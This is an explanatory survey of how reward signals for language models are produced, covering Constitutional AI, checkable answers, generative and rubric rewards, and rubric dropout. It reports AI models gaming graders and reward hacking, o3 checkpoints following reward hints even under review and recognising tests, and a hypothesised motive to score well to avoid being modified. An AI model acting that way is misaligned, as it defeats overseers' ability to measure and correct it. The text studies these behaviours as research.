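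Researchers disagree about which explanation is more likely. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar test with odd and even numbers. The late checkpoint followed the reward hint more often than the early one or the released o3, and sometimes did so even when the prompt warned that a person would review its reasoning. One commenter thought safety training had reduced this behaviour "for mostly the right reasons", because OpenAI had probably not trained o3 on tests like this one. Someone involved in the research replied that o3 had partly learned to recognise tests designed to catch it, and that the tendency was "definitely not completely undone".

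A commenter on the researchers' LessWrong summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* also expected good safety training to make a model favour its developer over the grader. The commenter noted, however, that gpt-oss-120b had already had safety training and still leaned towards the grader.

Some evidence suggests that the effects in newer models are mild. The same LessWrong discussion quotes Anthropic's safety assessment of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's researchers found internal signs that the model was aware of being graded. When they suppressed these signs, the model earned less reward, so this awareness had been helping its score. But the changes were "primarily superficial", mostly in habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and the researchers saw no serious rise in misaligned behaviour. The signs were also weaker in deployment than in the training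 tasks.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* similarly calls the unintended things models do to score well "still somewhat incoherent", but adds that they increasingly resemble what a model would do if it were motivated to do well in training and evaluation. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several such motivations are about as plausible as wanting reward itself and carry different risks. The document method can't distinguish all of these motivations. A model that values a high score for its own sake would side with the grader, and so would one that wants a high score so that developers won't modify it. Only the second would have a reason to stop once its developers could no longer change it.

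## Rewards from written principles, rubrics and automatic checks

People are slow to compare responses and often can't tell which of two answers is true, so developers now get many of their rewards from other sources. A language model may compare responses using written principles or grade each one against a list of criteria, or a program may check the answer. Reinforcement learning then proceeds much as before, so the policy can still exploit any errors in the new source of reward.

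### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's first assistant gave evasive replies to sensitive questions, partly because of how the company had collected its harmlessness data. In *Constitutional AI*, published later the same year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a language model instead of people to provide the harmlessness labels. The only human input for harmlessness was 16 written principles and some worked examples in the prompts. People still provided the helpfulness labels.

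The method begins with an assistant that Anthropic trained only to be helpful, so it goes along with harmful requests. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers then have the model criticise its reply and rewrite it to remove the harm. In the new reply, the assistant calls the hacking an invasion of privacy and advises against it.

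The researchers repeated this four times for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random each time. People had written about 42,000 of the prompts, and a language model had written the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, together with ordinary helpful responses, so that reinforcement learning started from a policy that already handled harmful requests reasonably well.

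The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. The criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the rewritten replies were better anyway. With large models, skipping the criticism step made no noticeable difference to harmlessness scores. The researchers kept the step because it might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

The second phase produces the reward:

1. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt.
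2. A *feedback model*, normally one trained only to predict text, receives the conversation, one principle, and the two responses as options A and B. One principle asks which response "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. The probabilities that the feedback model gives to A and B become the label.
4. A reward model trains on these 182,831 comparisons and on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.
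5. Reinforcement learning trains the policy against that reward model, as in ordinary RLHF.

The feedback model's labels are probabilities, whereas a human label records only a choice. If the label gives A a probability p, the loss for the pair is −p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B). This is lowest when the reward model also predicts p, which requires A's score to exceed B's by log(p/(1 − p)), or 0.85 points for a label of 70%. A label of 100% would push the scores apart without limit. Probabilities worked much better than all-or-nothing labels, probably because the feedback model's confidence was fairly accurate.

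In one variant, the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing between two responses. Its reasoning usually ended in a clear choice, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on them gave more extreme responses. The researchers got better results by clamping the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. For a pair labelled with 99% confidence, this reduces the best-fitting difference in reward scores from 4.6 points to 0.41.

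### AI labels against human labels

Crowdworkers made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness in conversations with 24 versions of the models. The policies trained with AI labels were less harmful than equally helpful policies trained only with human labels. They were also almost never evasive, and usually explained why they objected to a request.

The test gave the AI labels an advantage. Anthropic had told these crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The people who labelled the original harmlessness data had no such instruction, and the researchers thought their choices had probably rewarded evasion. The two groups of policies also started from different models. The result shows that a capable model with suitable principles can replace a large set of human labels, but it doesn't show that the model judges harm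 better than people given the same instructions.

However, principles are much quicker to change than human labels. When some policies overreacted to harmful prompts, the researchers rewrote the principles to discourage accusatory responses, and behaviour seemed to improve. With human labels, they would have had to collect the labels again. A list of 16 principles is also short enough for anyone to read, unlike tens of thousands of individual choices, which nobody can usefully summarise.

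Overoptimisation still occurred. Policies trained for too long became harsh or added the same reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies. Automatic labelling makes this easier to correct, because a developer can label the new policy's responses after every round. Bai and colleagues suggested this but left it for later work.

New AI labels can't correct the feedback model's mistakes, such as consistently misreading a principle. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the target in such training as another model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots.

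In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. The document mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, whereas the 2022 principles were short, separate instructions. The 2022 results are therefore weak evidence about how well the new constitution works.

### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check the model's output without a judge. It can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run code on a set of tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason from rewards of this kind. It started from a base model with no supervised fine-tuning, and its reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to the right format for the reasoning and answer. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong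 school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek did not use learned reward models on reasoning tasks because it found that policies exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning. It also said that retraining them to keep up takes a lot of compute and complicates the process.

R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each question, and GRPO turned their rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Leaving the format reward aside, suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If two of the 16 are correct, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Even a perfect check can therefore produce the low reward variance that slows learning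 with some reward models. Developers address this by choosing questions that are neither too easy nor too hard for the policy.

A program that checks answers applies the same rule to every response, however unusual, so it doesn't have to generalise from a labelled sample, but it checks very little. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward for the final answer doesn't depend on how the model reached it. On a question with four options, a guess with invented reasoning earns the full reward a quarter of the time. The programs that passed two easy tests and misled their evaluators showed that weak tests are no better.

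A strict rule can also reject good answers, such as those written in an unexpected form. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer StepFun, compares a standard program for checking mathematics with a model that verifies answers to science and mathematics questions. Over 450 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy trained with the model as verifier did 2.0% better on average. Using a model means relying partly on a judge again, but recognising a known answer in different words is far easier than judging an essay.

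### Where DeepSeek kept reward models

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and general questions. Its reward didn't measure any of these qualities. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added example answers, a reward for the share of words in the right language, and a final stage of reinforcement learning with two learned reward models.

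One reward model scored helpfulness. It learned from 66,000 pairs of responses, in which DeepSeek's earlier model V3, rather than people, chose the better response. V3 judged each pair four times with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than one point. DeepSeek also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. The other reward model scored safety and learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek states that these labels followed its safety guidelines but does not say whether people or a model assigned the labels.

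The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, so it did not constrain the form of the reasoning. The safety model scored both the reasoning and the answer, because harmful content can appear in either.

That last stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the final 400. With longer training, the helpfulness reward kept rising while results on competitive programming fell. DeepSeek calls this reward hacking, which is plausible, but the programming scores alone can't confirm it. The helpfulness model had trained only on questions that needed no reasoning, so the policy might have lost programming skill even if every helpfulness score had been right. InstructGPT's reading comprehension also declined in much the same way.

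### Reward models that write a judgement

Some developers use generative reward models, which write a critique before they give a verdict or a score. Their main attraction, described in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), is that they can work out what matters in each case. For example, the logic of the code may matter far more than its comments for one programming question and far less for another. This could help with unfamiliar prompts, because the model can draw on what it learned in pretraining instead of extending a pattern from labelled pairs.

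Developers usually train these models by rewarding correct verdicts. With only two possible verdicts, a judge that writes a worthless critique and then guesses is rewarded half the time. The same paper argues that this is therefore a poor way to teach a model to judge, and Lai and colleagues had found many correct choices with unsound explanations. *EnGRICH* (2026) addresses the problem with a limited set of human-written critiques. A larger model turns them into reference criteria, which help train the judge's reasons as well as its verdicts. This method uses fewer human labels, each containing more information.

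A written judgement is also noisier than a plain score, since the judge may reason differently each time it reads the same response. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes ordinary reward models as leading the public benchmarks but being opaque and prone to surface biases, and generative ones as easier to interpret but less consistent. Averaging several judgements reduces the noise, but not any bias they share.

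### Rubric rewards

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria against which a model grades a response. Each criterion k has a weight w, and the judge marks it as satisfied (s = 1) or not (s = 0). The reward is the satisfied share of the total weight:

reward = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Suppose a parent asks about a baby's high fever. The rubric gives 5 points for recommending urgent care, 3 for asking the baby's age and 2 for clear language. A clear reply that asks the age but never mentions urgent care earns 5 of the 10 points, a reward of 0.5. If the judge wrongly gives it credit for recommending urgent care, the reward doubles to 1.

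A judge that is given a rubric doesn't have to infer what a good answer should contain from people's choices on other prompts. It still has to decide whether a response meets each criterion, even when the response is unlike any in its training data. The rubric's writer has to include every important quality, because training doesn't reward the policy for qualities the rubric omits.

Some developers use human preferences to improve the rubrics. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a model writes a rubric for each research question and receives a reward when the rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. The human comparisons train the rubric writer, whereas they would once have trained a reward model. The rubric writer then has to produce good rubrics for questions on which nobody has compared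 reports.

Other papers train the judge model that applies the rubric. For example, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a smaller judge to match the median score that several leading models, using the same rubric, give each response on each criterion. Taking the median removes an unusual mistake by one model, but not a mistake that most of them make.

### Overoptimising a rubric

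Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, measured how far a policy can exploit a rubric. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they tested the policy on questions from a different source. Both the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs about 20 times as much to run, graded the answers. The medical test used rubrics written by physicians.

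On the medical test, both judges' scores for the largest model rose at first. The outside judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score on the same answers kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On the science test, the outside judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Gao and colleagues had found the same rise and fall with learned reward models.

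Strictness alone would not explain why the outside judge's scores fell while the other judge's rose, because a stricter judge would give lower scores throughout. The answers had also got worse. Late in training they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria such as "well-organized" but added little content. On the science test, every answer from late in training reached the length limit, so some of the fall in scores may come from answers that were cut short. The outside judge is also a language model, and no physicians graded these answers.

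The remedy is to ignore a random part of the rubric at each step. A template that satisfies one generic criterion then earns a reward only when that criterion is included. All responses to a prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

The researchers worked out the effect on a response's lead over the others in its group, before GRPO rescales it. If c is the lead from one criterion and each criterion is dropped with probability f, then

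average lead = (1 − f) Σ c  
variance = f(1 − f) Σ c²

Two responses might each lead by 4 points, the first through a single criterion and the second by 1 point on each of four. With f at 50%, both lead by 2 points on average. The first response's lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2. The second's is between 1 and 3 in seven cases out of eight, with a standard deviation of 1. Broad improvements therefore give a steadier signal than a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation of their results.

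The table shows the outside judge's average score over steps 400 to 600, by the share of criteria dropped.

| Model size | Medical, none | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, none | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

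Dropout helped in nearly every setting, but it reduced the later decline more than it raised the peak. On the medical test, the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with half the criteria dropped. On the science test, the score with half the criteria dropped peaked at 69.8% but still fell 16.4 points by step 600. Stopping training at the right moment would have preserved more quality than dropout did, but a developer needs the expensive outside judge to know when to stop. The reward on the medical training questions would not have shown this, since late in training it averaged 98.0% without dropout and 97.6% with it.

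Most of the gain was on criteria about substance. With half the criteria dropped during training, the largest model met 44.0% of the criteria for taking the patient's context into account at step 600, compared with 31.3% without dropout. Scores on communication criteria hardly changed.

Dropout works less well when criteria in a rubric overlap. If three criteria test the same thing, dropping each with 50% probability removes all three in only 12.5% of steps. The researchers tried grouping similar criteria and dropping them together, which raised the outside score further on both tests at every model size. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the responses was worse still, perhaps because those were the ones the policy was learning to exploit. Each setting had only one training run, so the smaller differences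 may be noise.

### What developers described in 2026

Three technical reports from 2026 show how developers combine these methods in practice.

| Report | Where answers can be checked | Other tasks | Human contribution to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Rules and test cases | Rubrics, with the policy as its own judge | A "minimal set" of annotations |
| GLM-5 | Judge models and other automatic evaluation | Rules, ordinary and generative reward models | Source of the labels not given |
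| Step 3.5 Flash | Rules and verifier models | A generative reward model that compares pairs | Source of the labels not given |

DeepSeek has moved furthest from the original method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping ordinary reward models. For tasks that are hard to check, the policy itself grades responses against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek reports that this produces robust scores with few human labels, but gives no figures comparing it with a separate judge. One risk is that a policy that has learned something false may state it in an answer and then mark the answer correct, an error that a separate judge might catch.

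DeepSeek also applies these rewards to the final model only indirectly. It uses them to train more than ten specialist models, then trains one final model to match the specialists' probabilities on responses that the final model generates. The final model can therefore learn any bad behaviour that a specialist picked up from its reward.

The Chinese developer Zhipu still uses ordinary reward models for general tasks such as writing, translation and role-play. *GLM-5* (2026) describes combining them with rules and generative reward models, because each has a different weakness. Rules are precise but cover little. Ordinary reward models are efficient and consistent but easier to exploit, while generative ones are harder to exploit but noisier. Zhipu also trains on responses written by human experts, because optimising only on model-written text had tended to produce wordy and formulaic answers.

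StepFun's generative reward model is close to the original method. It compares each response with a fixed reference and estimates the probability that the response would be preferred. It learns from preference pairs, with nearly the same loss as an ordinary reward model. StepFun calls the pairs "curated", which could mean that people labelled them, that models did, or both. The same doubt applies to GLM-5. Two of the three developers therefore still train reward models for tasks without checkable answers, but it's unclear how much those models learn from people.

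Combining rewards doesn't guarantee that the most reliable one will have the most influence. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. A judge marks each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, giving a score between 5 and 25, and for some of the data a program awards either 0 or 25. The developers combine rubric and program in a ratio of 9 to 1, and describe the program as an anchor against reward hacking. If that ratio is the weight on each score, failing the program's check lowers the combined reward by 2.5 points, and a prediction can make up the difference by raising its average mark from the judge by about 0.6.

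All of these reports come from Chinese developers, so they are a poor guide to practice at Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. OpenAI was still training on human approval in April 2025, when it added users' ratings to GPT-4o's rewards.
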